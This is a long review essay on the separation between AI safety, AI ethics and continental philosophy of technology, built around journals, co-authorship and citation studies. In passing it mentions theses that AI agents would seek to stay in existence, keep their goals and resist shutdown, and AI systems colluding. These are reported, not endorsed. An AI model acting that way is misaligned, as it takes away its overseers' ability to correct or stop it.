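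Two of the founding papers of AI safety appeared there. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. It also defended the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) asked whether AI should be aligned with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Gabriel argued that nobody needs to find the one true morality first, because people who disagree might still accept fair principles for AI. He also placed alignment within a longer history of thought about the moral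 character of technology, which is also Feenberg's subject.

Neither article has an obvious counterpart in *Minds and Machines* that draws on Heidegger or Simondon. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian paper that would suit the journal's interest in machine minds, appeared on arXiv instead. It treats alignment as a pseudo-problem. On its view, an AI system is equipment, like Heidegger's hammer, which people notice least when it works best, and its purposes must come from a human being who has to live with the consequences. The paper also argues that values are incommensurable, and that anyone who turns them into optimisation targets has already mistaken them for resources. It recommends an engineering remedy of better training data, better verification and tighter feedback.

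A safety researcher could accept most of the remedy, since much of alignment research consists of that. The diagnosis has a bigger gap, because Bostrom's 2012 argument requires only a system that pursues some goal competently, not one that cares about anything in Heidegger's sense. Calling the system equipment does not show that it will stop. A reviewer from the safety side would raise this kind of objection at once, which is the best reason to publish such papers in a journal that both sides read.

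*Ethics and Information Technology* is the youngest of the four. Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher at Delft, founded it in 1999 and has been editor-in-chief ever since. Its stated policy, in *Aims and scope*, is to accept good work from any philosophical tradition. Its *Editors* page lists Feenberg on the board, along with Philip Agre, an American computer scientist who used Heidegger's account of everyday activity to design AI programs in the 1980s and 1990s. Lucas Introna, a co-editor, has written at length on phenomenology and information technology. Judging by its policy and editors, the journal is as well placed as any to bring the two literatures together.

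Its alignment article is *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multi-objective problem* (2018), by Peter Vamplew and four colleagues. They argue that a system which adds all its aims into one score is badly suited to alignment, because enough speed can then compensate for any amount of danger. If the designer keeps separate scores, the system can reject every plan below a minimum level of safety, however fast the plan is. The incommensurability of values, which *The Metaphysics We Train* presents as fatal to alignment, is close to the problem that Vamplew and colleagues were trying to solve. Jane Mummery, one of the co-authors, is a philosopher who had already written a book on post-metaphysical ethics, a subject that grew out of the work of Heidegger and Derrida. Someone counting joint papers might therefore find a link here that they would miss by searching the abstract for continental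 names.

The Digitale Bibliotheek lists three candidates for the continental half of the pair in one 2024 issue: Xiaomei Bi's *An Ellulian analysis of propaganda in the context of generative AI*, Simon Fischer's *Negotiating becoming: a Nietzschean critique of large language models*, and an article on the phenomenology of language models. Bi relies on Jacques Ellul and Fischer on Nietzsche, while Vamplew and colleagues rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, so the main authorities again do not overlap.

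A paper closer to Bi's article appeared in a different journal. Christian Tarsney's *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, starts from the worry that language models could spread political misinformation on an unprecedented scale. Tarsney wants stricter standards against deception for AI-generated content than for human speech. Ellul thought propaganda had become part of the ordinary working of technological societies, which would make a standard for individual messages look inadequate. This leaves a real disagreement to pursue between the two papers.

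### How AI safety entered analytic philosophy

Tarsney's article appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a journal for philosophy "in the Analytic Tradition", according to its subtitle. In 2025 the journal published a whole issue on AI safety. The Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in the issue, totaling nearly 600 pages.

The special issue grew out of a 2023 fellowship for philosophers run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, which counts the issue among the fellowship's results. In June of that year CAIS advertised a call for papers with a deadline of November 1. The editors were Kirk-Giannini, whose papers feature in the fellowship's news, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. Seven of the 22 first authors also appear in that news: William D'Alessandro, J. Dmitri Gallow, Goldstein, Jacqueline Harding, Robert Long, Nathaniel Sharadin and Elliott Thornley. Several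 of them circulated drafts of their contributions in 2023.

AI safety gained a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* because a safety organisation paid for philosophers' time, not because the journal's usual authors had gradually become interested. The issue still includes criticism of safety work. In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, Herman Cappelen and his co-authors argue that under certain assumptions safety measures make catastrophe worse, because they let a system grow more powerful before it fails.

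The issue also continues a debate that began in *Minds and Machines* in 2012 with Bostrom's convergence thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental divergence*, published thirteen years later, uses decision theory to test that thesis. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open. He does not find the same bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the argument supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

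One of the 22 titles refers to a continental movement. In *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen take from the existentialists the idea that people can choose to become someone with different values. They argue that an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, would need the same capacity. Such a system, as Blackman puts it in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast interview with the two of them, would be free to reject whatever values its makers gave it. Their argument depends on general intelligence requiring this freedom, and Bostrom denied something close to that in 2012. He argued that a rational agent would normally protect its present goals, since by the standard of those goals a change would be a loss. Tubert and Tiehen therefore bring continental philosophy into a central dispute about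 alignment, but they draw on its theory of choice, so a search for the philosophers of technology would not find their paper.

In the issue's opening article, *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy. This broader definition includes most of AI ethics, but it would probably still exclude an essay on Enframing, because a Heideggerian author does not usually aim to make any particular system less harmful.

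*Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2025), published in *Philosophy Compass*, surveys AI safety for philosophers new to the subject. It concentrates on areas where philosophers have contributed or could contribute most: giving systems ethical principles, supervising systems more capable than their designers, understanding how models work inside, and ensuring that a system does not resist shutdown. CAIS's *About Us* page names Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers, who all work in the analytic tradition, as philosophers who helped to develop the field. Neither source excludes continental philosophers, but a newcomer who followed the names they give would not find any.

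The new journal *Philosophy of AI* is more explicit. Its founders, Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller, ask on its *About the Journal* page for work "with an analytic orientation, broadly construed", and say that *Minds and Machines*, *Philosophy & Technology* and *AI & Society* have a scope beyond either AI or philosophy. They also founded a society of the same name, which began in Erlangen in December 2023. Before helping to found this narrower journal, Müller helped bring AI risk into a shared one by editing the special issue of *Minds and Machines* in which Bostrom's 2012 paper appeared.

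According to Löhr's inaugural editorial, the journal's first volume opens with a paper on AI risk, *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne. They reduce the case for extinction to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems would destroy humanity. Each way a premise might fail is a "survival story", with its own evidence and policy. Four commentaries and a reply follow. In another article, Andrea Sauchelli asks whether some future AI systems might count as part of "us", which would make our extinction harder to define.

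An earlier attempt in the open-access journal *Philosophies* was less closely tied to one tradition. The call for its issue *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, which closed in December 2021, cited the Golem of Prague as a precedent and invited leading AI safety researchers to write about the control of AI and related philosophical questions.

No continental journal appears to have produced an issue on AI safety. The nearest equivalent is the Delft collection on postphenomenology and AI, which covers interfaces and explanation rather than alignment or catastrophe. An earlier issue of the same journal, also on the TU Delft site, included an article on ChatGPT and postphenomenology. Continental philosophers do write about AI, but they focus on other questions.

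### Whether a shared journal produces exchange

Publishing in the same journal does not ensure that two groups will respond to each other. At least three of the 33 articles in the 2025 issue of *Philosophy & Technology* are replies. Friedemann Bieber answers Nicholas Carroll on whether people should prefer human colleagues, Andrew Simon Zelny responds in the debate over which practices are worth reserving for humans, and Davide Battisti replies to Barbro Fröding and Peterson about love letters written by AI. In each case, the two parties were already arguing about the same question in much the same terms. No article in the issue is a reply from a Derridean to an alignment researcher, or the reverse.

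AI safety writers have also used the shared journals to debate one another. After Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defended language agents in *AI & Society*, Inchul Yum objected in *Philosophy & Technology* that agents which are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replied in the same journal with the four-page *Is Alignment Unsafe?* (2024). The exchange didn't need a continental philosopher, because all three writers agreed on what was at stake and what would count as an argument.

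The way journals assign papers to editors may help keep the two fields apart. At *Philosophy & Technology*, Iliadis is the associate editor for continental philosophy and David Watson is the associate editor for AI and machine learning. If a paper on Derrida goes to Iliadis and a paper on alignment goes to Watson, each will probably get reviewers from its own field. Reviewers often tell authors what else to read, so choosing them for their expertise in the paper's own field also removes the most likely source of citations to the other. This is a guess about procedure, and the journal's editors could easily test it from their records.

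A test of the journals' influence would have to account for self-selection, since authors who publish in *AI & Society* may already read more broadly. One way to do this is to compare the same authors' reference lists across venues. Goldstein, for example, has published on AI risk in *AI & Society*, *Philosophical Studies* and *Philosophy of AI*. If shared journals encourage wider reading, his papers in *AI & Society* should cite more philosophy of technology than his papers elsewhere. One author would provide only anecdotal evidence, but repeating the comparison for a dozen would make a modest study using only published references.

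Work from both sides can also appear in one reference list without sharing a journal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a preprint, cites an article by Vamplew and colleagues in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which publishes both kinds of work. It also cites the *Accelerate Manifesto* by Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, a left-wing call to turn capitalism's technology to other ends that owes a good deal to Marx and French theory. The manifesto is the cited text closest to continental thought, and the edition cited is from a small press in Mexico City, not a journal.

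## Collaboration and cross-reference between AI safety and AI ethics

One preprint with an unusual reference list shows that authors sometimes cross between literatures, but not how often. The two large studies that measure how separate AI safety is both compare it with AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether papers discuss the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from it. The meaning of both figures depends on what the same method would find if authors ignored the boundary, and on how the researchers assigned each person or paper to a field.

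### Homophily and chance

The 83.1% figure measures homophily, the share of links in a co-authorship network that join members of the same group. A link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. If 16 of 20 links join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, homophily is 80%.

Some of those 16 links would occur even if people chose their co-authors blindly. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, gave the usual way to work out how many. Cut every link in half, so that 20 links become 40 ends, and note which group each end belongs to. If the ends then paired up at random, the chance of getting two safety ends would be safety's share of the ends multiplied by itself, and the same goes for ethics. So:

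chance homophily = (safety's share of link ends)² + (ethics' share of link ends)²

The count uses link ends rather than members because a group whose members have many links each will attract more of the random pairings than its size suggests, as Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*.

In a hypothetical network of 20 co-authorship links, 10 are inside safety, 6 are inside ethics and 4 are between the two. Safety has 24 of the 40 link ends (two for each of its 10 links, plus one for each of the 4 cross-links) and ethics has 16. Their shares are 60% and 40%, so chance homophily, the share of links expected to fall within a field, is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. The observed 80% is 28 points higher. In a second network, with 18 links inside safety, 1 inside ethics and 1 between them, homophily is 95%, but safety has 37 of the 40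 ends, so chance alone would give 86%. The excess is only 9 points because nearly everyone in the network is a safety researcher, with few ethics researchers to write with.

The network with the higher raw figure therefore shows less separation when measured by the excess over chance. Other measures give a different result. Newman divides the excess by the largest excess the network could have had, which gives a coefficient that is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation. The balanced network scores 0.58 and the lopsided one 0.64. The scores are close because both networks have roughly two-fifths as many links between the groups as random pairing would produce. The balanced network has 4, compared with about 9.6 expected by chance, and the lopsided one has 1, compared with about 2.8.

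The lopsided score is also fragile, since it would change noticeably if the only collaboration between two ethics researchers had instead paired an ethics researcher with a safety researcher.

| Links inside safety | Links inside ethics | Links between | Homophily | By chance | Newman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 86% | 0.64 |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

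Changing one of the lopsided network's 20 links takes it from strong separation to none, although its raw homophily stays ten points above the balanced network's. A co-authorship network of AI safety researchers and continental philosophers of technology would be similarly lopsided because the philosophers mostly write alone, so a single collaboration could determine whether the two fields appear separated.

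Network researchers have not settled on a measure of homophily. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) illustrates the problem with raw homophily using random links among 100 points. Raw homophily is 50% if the points split 50:50 and about 96% if they split 98:2, although the links are random in both cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also compared pairs of molecules, treated as networks of atoms, and found that raw homophily and Newman's coefficient agreed on which was more homophilic only 73% of the time. Platonov and colleagues recommend the coefficient but note that adding a link within a group can lower it when its value is already low. Mironov and Prokhorenkova's replacement avoids that fault and gives the 50:50 network 0.59 and the 98:2 network 0.79. A study that reports homophily should at least report the value expected by chance alongside it.

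### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with all 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three (AIES, FAccT and SaTML) are close to ethics or safety. They excluded preprints, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

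They then drew up two lists of search terms from surveys of each field, 114 for safety (such as "reward hacking", "red teaming" and "interpretability") and 102 for ethics (such as "algorithmic bias", "surveillance technology" and "copyright"). Keeping only papers that matched at least one term left 11,831. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the lists caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false positive rates were high, at 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics.

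To remove papers that didn't belong, Roytburg and Miller gave each title and abstract to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked whether the paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them, respectively. They agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this last result as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 92.5% is the raw agreement rate, and kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance.

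The filtering is therefore fairly reliable, but the labelling is less so because it reused the search terms. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. An abstract containing the safety term "AI transparency" should also match the ethics term "transparency". "Validation" is a safety term too, so a paper on gender bias could be labelled mixed just because it describes the validation of its method.

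Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way, based on all their papers. They dropped everyone with a single paper because they had too few links to analyse, which cut the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed.

That last figure fits poorly with the idea of two closed communities, since just over half of the people who published more than once had used the vocabulary of both. But two papers picked at random from the 6,442 would together use both vocabularies about 59% of the time, and three papers would do so more often. Real authors mix the two less often than that, so they do tend to stay on one side, but the tendency is considerably weaker than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" would suggest.

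Reported homophily, the share of links that stay within a field, is 83.1% for the author network as a whole, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The result is reported as statistically significant against two null models, but no chance value is given. One can be worked out from the three percentages. For every link between the fields, there are about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 links inside a field, which matches the overall figure of 83.1% and implies that the calculation counted only links within safety, within ethics and between the two. Safety then has about 55% of the link ends and ethics about 45%, so about 51% of links would stay within a field by chance.

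Within-field links make up 83.1% of the total, compared with the 51% expected from random pairing. Links between the fields are about a third as common as they would be by chance, and Newman's assortativity coefficient is about 0.66. Newman calculated similar values of 0.62 for sexual partners grouped by race in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own regional conference.

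The null models do not correct for the fact that the labels and the links come from the same papers. If two colleagues write three papers together on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and publish nothing else at these conferences, both are labelled pure safety authors, and their link counts as evidence that safety researchers prefer to work with each other. But they might have chosen each other because they share an office. Shuffling the labels at random removes this built-in resemblance between co-authors, so the real network would look more divided by field than the shuffled ones even if people had no preference about field.

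Under the published rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would be on both their records and at least one of them would no longer be pure. Yet the 83.1% figure includes links between the two fields, so some mixed authors must have been counted on one side or the other, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how. A cleaner test would label each author using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question, or use something external such as their department.

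Roytburg and Miller's second network, which links papers that share an author, partly avoids the problem because a paper's label comes from its own words and its links come from its authors. Homophily here is 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance, so Newman's coefficient falls to 0.40. Only 46.5% of safety papers' links lead to other safety papers, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller think the literature looks more connected than its authors are because a small number of people write on both sides. That is plausible, and the paper network does exaggerate these people's effect, since a researcher with five papers in each field creates 25 cross-links alone. But the author network understates their effect, and the true separation is probably somewhere between what the two networks show.

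### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller used two kinds of null model, which are randomised versions of a network. One keeps every link in place and shuffles the labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes whom each author is linked to. They ran each model 1,000 times and counted how often the random version produced a larger value than the real network.

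Roytburg and Miller used shuffled labels to test how much the connections between safety and ethics depend on the best-connected authors. They looked at the shortest paths between researchers in the two fields, counted in co-authorship steps. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of these paths, compared with 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so only about five percentage points are related to the boundary between the fields. For the top 5% of authors, the figures are 88.1% and 86.4%.

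The gap is wider against the rewired network, in which the top 1% carry 38.3%. But rewiring also breaks up research teams, so any real group of scientists would probably show more concentration than its rewired version.

*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, describes a similar pattern within AI safety. In a co-authorship network built from 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, a small group of researchers, each with several affiliations, kept the network connected. The students were still asking readers to check their data, but the finding tentatively suggests that dependence on a few people is normal for the field and may not result from its quarrel with ethics.

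Roytburg and Miller also tested the effect of removing the best-connected authors. After 100 removals, the top 1% carried 0.0% of the paths, and they describe the central bridges as having vanished. The figure was also 0.0% in both null models. The top 1% of 4,564 people is only about 46, so the removals had most likely taken out the whole group. After 50 removals, the figure was 13.2%, against 14.1% with shuffled labels, and the difference was not significant. In the preprint's abstract, they claimed that removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". The version they published in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026 has a shorter abstract without that sentence.

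Removing the best-connected people gives a somewhat stronger result, with homophily among authors rising steadily from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and 90.7% after 400. People with many co-authors seem to be the ones who cross between the fields, but they also tend to have more papers, and so more opportunities to use a term from the other list.

The last main measure is reachability, the share of pairs connected by a path of a given length. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, clearly below the 21.5% found when labels are shuffled. However, pairs within the same field also fall below that baseline, averaging 19.3%, probably because pure authors have fewer papers, and so fewer links, than the mixed authors whose labels the shuffling spreads around. About half of the shortfall is therefore unrelated to crossing between fields.

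Within five steps, 23.6% of safety pairs are connected, but only 15.0% of ethics pairs are. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers. AI ethics looks like a scattered set of small groups, as one might expect of a field that draws on so many disciplines. At seven steps, 34.8% of pairs within a field are connected, compared with 33.8% of pairs across fields, and the difference is no longer significant.

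Of these results, the homophily figures are the best evidence for a divide, even allowing for how the labels were made. The bridge figures mostly reflect how scientific collaboration works in any field.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study examined the content of papers, not their authorship. Its current version covers 3,555 papers, with the AIES and FAccT proceedings on the ethics side and papers collected by hand from safety organisations on the safety side.

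They wanted to know how each paper positions itself towards the other field, and they used two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper takes up the other field's positions and arguments. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one frame. A polemic against AI safety would score high on engagement and low on integration. Combining the scales produces four modes:

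- disengagement, which is low on both
- radical confrontation, which has high engagement and low integration
- compartmentalised coexistence, which handles both sets of concerns but hardly discusses the other field's views
- critical bridging, which is high on both

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from its full text and supplied supporting quotations. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The percentages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give for the rest imply 72 papers in compartmentalised coexistence, 59 in critical bridging and 32 in radical confrontation, or 163 in total. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

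The instructions to the model account for part of the 95.4%. Working on the other field's topics did not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about training models on human feedback, or a safety paper that tested for fairness, would get the lowest mark unless it also discussed the other field as a field. Papers that mention the other field once in their introduction evidently count as disengaged too, since a quarter of ethics papers and two-fifths of safety papers refer to the other field, but very few avoid the label. The shares of papers with no such reference, 75% for ethics and 60% for safety, are closer to what most people would mean by two literatures ignoring each other.

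Safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety. This may be because safety researchers read more widely, or because of which papers were sampled. The safety sample includes papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff write about policy and are likely to mention fairness or accountability. The ethics sample has no similar group whose work would lead them to mention alignment.

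To test the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Platonov and colleagues note that Newman's coefficient has the same form. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which are moderate and fair by the usual rules of thumb. After Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read the model's reasons and revised their own scores, it rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

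Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the second pair of numbers when they discuss the study's limits, and they call the check independent. But a person who has read the model's argument is no longer an independent judge. The revision may well have corrected real oversights, since a model doesn't get tired halfway through a long paper. It may also have led the authors to accept the model's errors. The first pair is the fairer guide to how reproducible the scores are, and those numbers are not high.

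This disagreement matters less for the headline finding than for claims that depend on the 163 exceptions. If the model had missed as many engaged papers as it found, 91% of papers would still be disengaged, but moving twenty of the exceptions from one mode to another would considerably change the distribution of modes.

Of the 32 papers in the "radical confrontation" category, 26 come from the ethics side. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints behind the quarrel. Critics of AI safety hold that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics hold that its calls for justice or inclusion are too general for an engineer to build into a system. Both complaints are familiar from public argument, but fewer than 1% of the papers in the sample focus on this kind of confrontation.

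Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a model to record each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discusses. In 1,254 such records, all from the 163 papers that address the other field, the paper endorses the risk or remedy in 71%, accepts it with qualifications in 26% and contests it in 1.4%. Nobody checked these records against human judgement. If they are roughly right, these papers mostly accept that the harms that concern the other field are real.

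### Shared topics without shared discussion

AI safety and AI ethics study some of the same problems, despite the low rate of discussion between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks and remedies for each field, and one of them used each paper's title and abstract to assign it up to three categories. Even among disengaged papers, 28% of the categories assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list. Both fields work on explaining what models do, unreliable benchmarks, weak regulation and distributional shift.

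Safety and ethics papers often approach shared topics differently. On changing data, safety papers mostly examine whether performance drops, while ethics papers examine whether a system that treated two groups equally in testing still does so afterwards. On explanation, safety papers tend to focus on whether researchers can monitor and control the model, while ethics papers focus on whether a person whom an algorithm has turned down can understand why and do something about it. Recourse for people whom a system has refused, workplace management by algorithm and environmental harm belong almost entirely to ethics, and systems that improve themselves or collude with one another belong almost entirely to safety. Nearly half of the ethics papers (843) concern bias in automated decisions.

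The language of AI safety and AI ethics papers may be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with papers on similar subjects getting similar numbers, and compared the two fields year by year. The similarity has risen, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warn that some of the recent rise could come from authors using AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform.

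Papers that engage with the other field do so much more on questions about values and government than on engineering. Discrimination appears as a risk in 42% to 50% of papers in the three engaged modes, against 35% of disengaged papers, but techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness appear in only 18% to 25%, against 30% of disengaged papers. These differences are not individually significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, though most categories show the same pattern. The pattern makes sense, since a paper on a new fairness metric has much less reason to discuss the purpose of AI safety than an essay on whose risks should come first. If philosophers have any advantage in connecting the two fields, it is on questions about values and government.

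### Reading the two studies together

The studies share more material than their different methods suggest. AIES and FAccT supply 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 papers and essentially all of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics sample. Their safety samples differ more because Roytburg and Miller took only papers that had passed conference review, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from companies and institutes. Both samples show separation despite their different weaknesses, which is some reassurance that neither result is just a product of the sources chosen.

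Roytburg and Miller found that half of the repeat authors have worked on both sides, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that hardly any paper discusses the other side. Language-processing research probably explains much of this apparent conflict. A third of Roytburg and Miller's papers come from language-processing conferences, where a researcher might publish one paper on jailbreaking and another on gender stereotypes in translation. That researcher counts as a mixed author, but neither paper needs to discuss AI safety or AI ethics as fields, so a reader applying Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scale would call both disengaged.

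This affects what one should conclude. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the topics overlap while the people keep apart. Taken with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results, their own 51% points at least partly the other way. Quite a few people move between the topics, but they rarely bring the arguments of one field into papers on the other. Joint conferences and mixed review panels, which Roytburg and Miller recommend, would introduce people who in many cases already know both subjects. Whether it would get them to argue with each other in print is less clear. (Their search terms are crude enough that some of the 51% may never have crossed in any serious sense, so this reading is tentative.)

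Neither study searched philosophy journals or books, so both samples exclude articles in *AI & Society* or *Minds and Machines*, the special issue of *Philosophical Studies* and books on the philosophy of technology, unless an author also appears on one of the lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 35 sources include two Oxford centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, where analytic philosophers worked on existential risk and the long-term future. None of the 35 is a centre for phenomenology, critical theory or the philosophy of technology. The 60% of safety papers that never mention AI ethics omit a field that publishes at neighbouring conferences, often in the same technical vocabulary. Continental philosophers of technology have neither of those advantages, and neither study measures how much difference that makes.

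## Citation maps of analytic and continental philosophy

Philosophers have mapped the journals that both of those studies left out, mostly to find out how philosophy divides up, and in particular whether analytic and continental philosophers form separate groups. None of these maps covers AI safety, but AI safety entered philosophy through analytic journals. If analytic and continental philosophers rarely use the same sources, part of the distance between AI safety and continental philosophy of technology is older than AI safety. The maps give different answers, mainly because they use different samples and show different things.

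### How Noichl built his map

Maximilian Noichl, then at the University of Vienna, made the largest map, which covers 68,152 articles. Noichl (2020), in *Modeling disciplinary structure with uniform manifold approximation and projection*, gave a short summary of the work. (The summary gives 75,942 articles but the same number of citations, so the two figures probably come from different stages of filtering.)

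He looked up the 1,349 philosophy journals listed by PhilPapers in Web of Science and removed 32 large ones that belonged mainly to other disciplines, such as history. From the rest he kept the 87,820 articles that had more than three citations. He then dropped the 19,668 articles that had fewer than three sources in common with the others.

The map relies on bibliographic coupling, the overlap between reference lists. Long lists overlap more easily than short ones, and Noichl corrected for this with a measure called cosine similarity. If each source appears once in a list, the measure is:

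similarity = shared sources ÷ √(length of list A × length of list B)

Suppose one article cites 10 sources, another cites 40, and 4 sources appear in both lists. The articles' similarity is 4 ÷ √400, or 0.2. If the second article cited only 10 sources, the same overlap would give 0.4.

The 68,152 articles cite 159,647 different sources, and each source adds a dimension along which articles can differ. To map the articles, Noichl first merged sources that tend to be cited together, which left 400 factors. For example, if almost everyone who cites a certain work by Gareth Evans also cites one by Saul Kripke, the two can become one factor with little loss of information. A program called UMAP then linked each article to the 50 most similar ones and moved the articles around the page until strongly linked articles lay close together.

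A flat map of this kind always distorts distances. For example, four points that are all equally far from one another form a triangular pyramid, and no drawing on paper can keep all six distances equal. Noichl's earlier map of 55,327 papers, which appeared in *Visualizing the Structure of Philosophy from the 1950s to Today* (2018) on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, placed Marxism between the philosophy of biology and mathematical logic. When the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out this placement in the comments, Noichl replied that in two dimensions a small, tight cluster can end up almost anywhere.

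For this reason he looked for clusters in a separate reduction of the full data, to 30 dimensions, instead of in the picture. He used a program called hDBSCAN to find dense groups. It starts with all the articles joined together and gradually raises the closeness that two articles need to stay joined. As groups break up, it keeps pieces with at least 300 articles as possible clusters and treats smaller pieces as "noise". It then selects the groups that hold together over the widest range of required closeness. Noichl named the resulting 31 clusters himself, using their most common words, journals and cited works.

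### A continental cluster but no analytic one

Noichl identified one of the 31 clusters as continental philosophy. Its articles often cite Heidegger, Husserl, Merleau-Ponty, Arendt, Foucault, Derrida and Judith Butler. Finding a single cluster went against several writers who had argued that the tradition is too varied to count as one thing. Articles in analytic philosophy fell into separate clusters on knowledge, metaphysics, language, free will and other subjects.

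The continental cluster has many links to the rest of philosophy, above all to a cluster on society and justice, where authors mostly cite Rawls. It is also linked to a cluster on the philosophy of biology that includes much history of science. Noichl concluded that continental philosophy is well integrated into practical philosophy, and he judged that people generally overstate the divide between the two traditions. He argued that anyone who speaks of such a divide should also speak of one between epistemology and the philosophy of science, which his map separates too. A cluster analysis of doctoral programmes, reported in Daily Nous' *A New Topography of Philosophy* (2022), also put philosophy of science in its own group. Noichl limited his conclusion to roughly the last thirty years of English-language philosophy.

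The lack of an analytic cluster is weaker evidence against a divide than it may seem. It shows that analytic philosophers who work on different subjects cite different things, but not how often any of them cite the same works as continental philosophers. The links between clusters are better evidence, but Noichl did not report how many there are or how many one would expect by chance, and the previous section showed that such figures can't be judged without that comparison.

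It is also unclear how much of the continental cluster is philosophy. Its five most common journals are *Theory and Society*, *Human Studies*, *Critical Inquiry*, *Sociological Theory* and *Diacritics*, which publish a lot of sociology and literary theory. Its most cited authors include the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Harold Garfinkel, and Benedict Anderson, who wrote about nationalism. Noichl acknowledged that not all of these authors would count as philosophers. The cluster may therefore consist of work by people in several disciplines who read the same theorists, and some of its links to other parts of the map may come from sociologists.

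Opponents can appear close together on a citation map because they share sources, as Verbeek and Zwier do. A Daily Nous reader noted that in Kreuzman's earlier study of how often philosophers are cited together, Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn had a correlation of 0.98, though they disagreed deeply about how science works. If continental philosophers and alignment researchers began to argue with each other in print, they would move closer together on a map like Noichl's.

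### Where philosophy of technology falls

Noichl's results have no cluster for philosophy of technology. His supplementary report lists the most common words, phrases, journals and cited works for each of the 31 clusters, and the word "technology" appears only in the phrase "enhancement technology", in a cluster on moral philosophy and embryo research. *Techné* and *Philosophy & Technology* are not among the leading journals of any cluster. *Being and Time* is among the most cited works in both the continental cluster and a cluster on Kant, but Heidegger's essay on technology is on neither list. Ellul, Simondon, Stiegler, Feenberg, Ihde and Verbeek do not appear on any of the lists.

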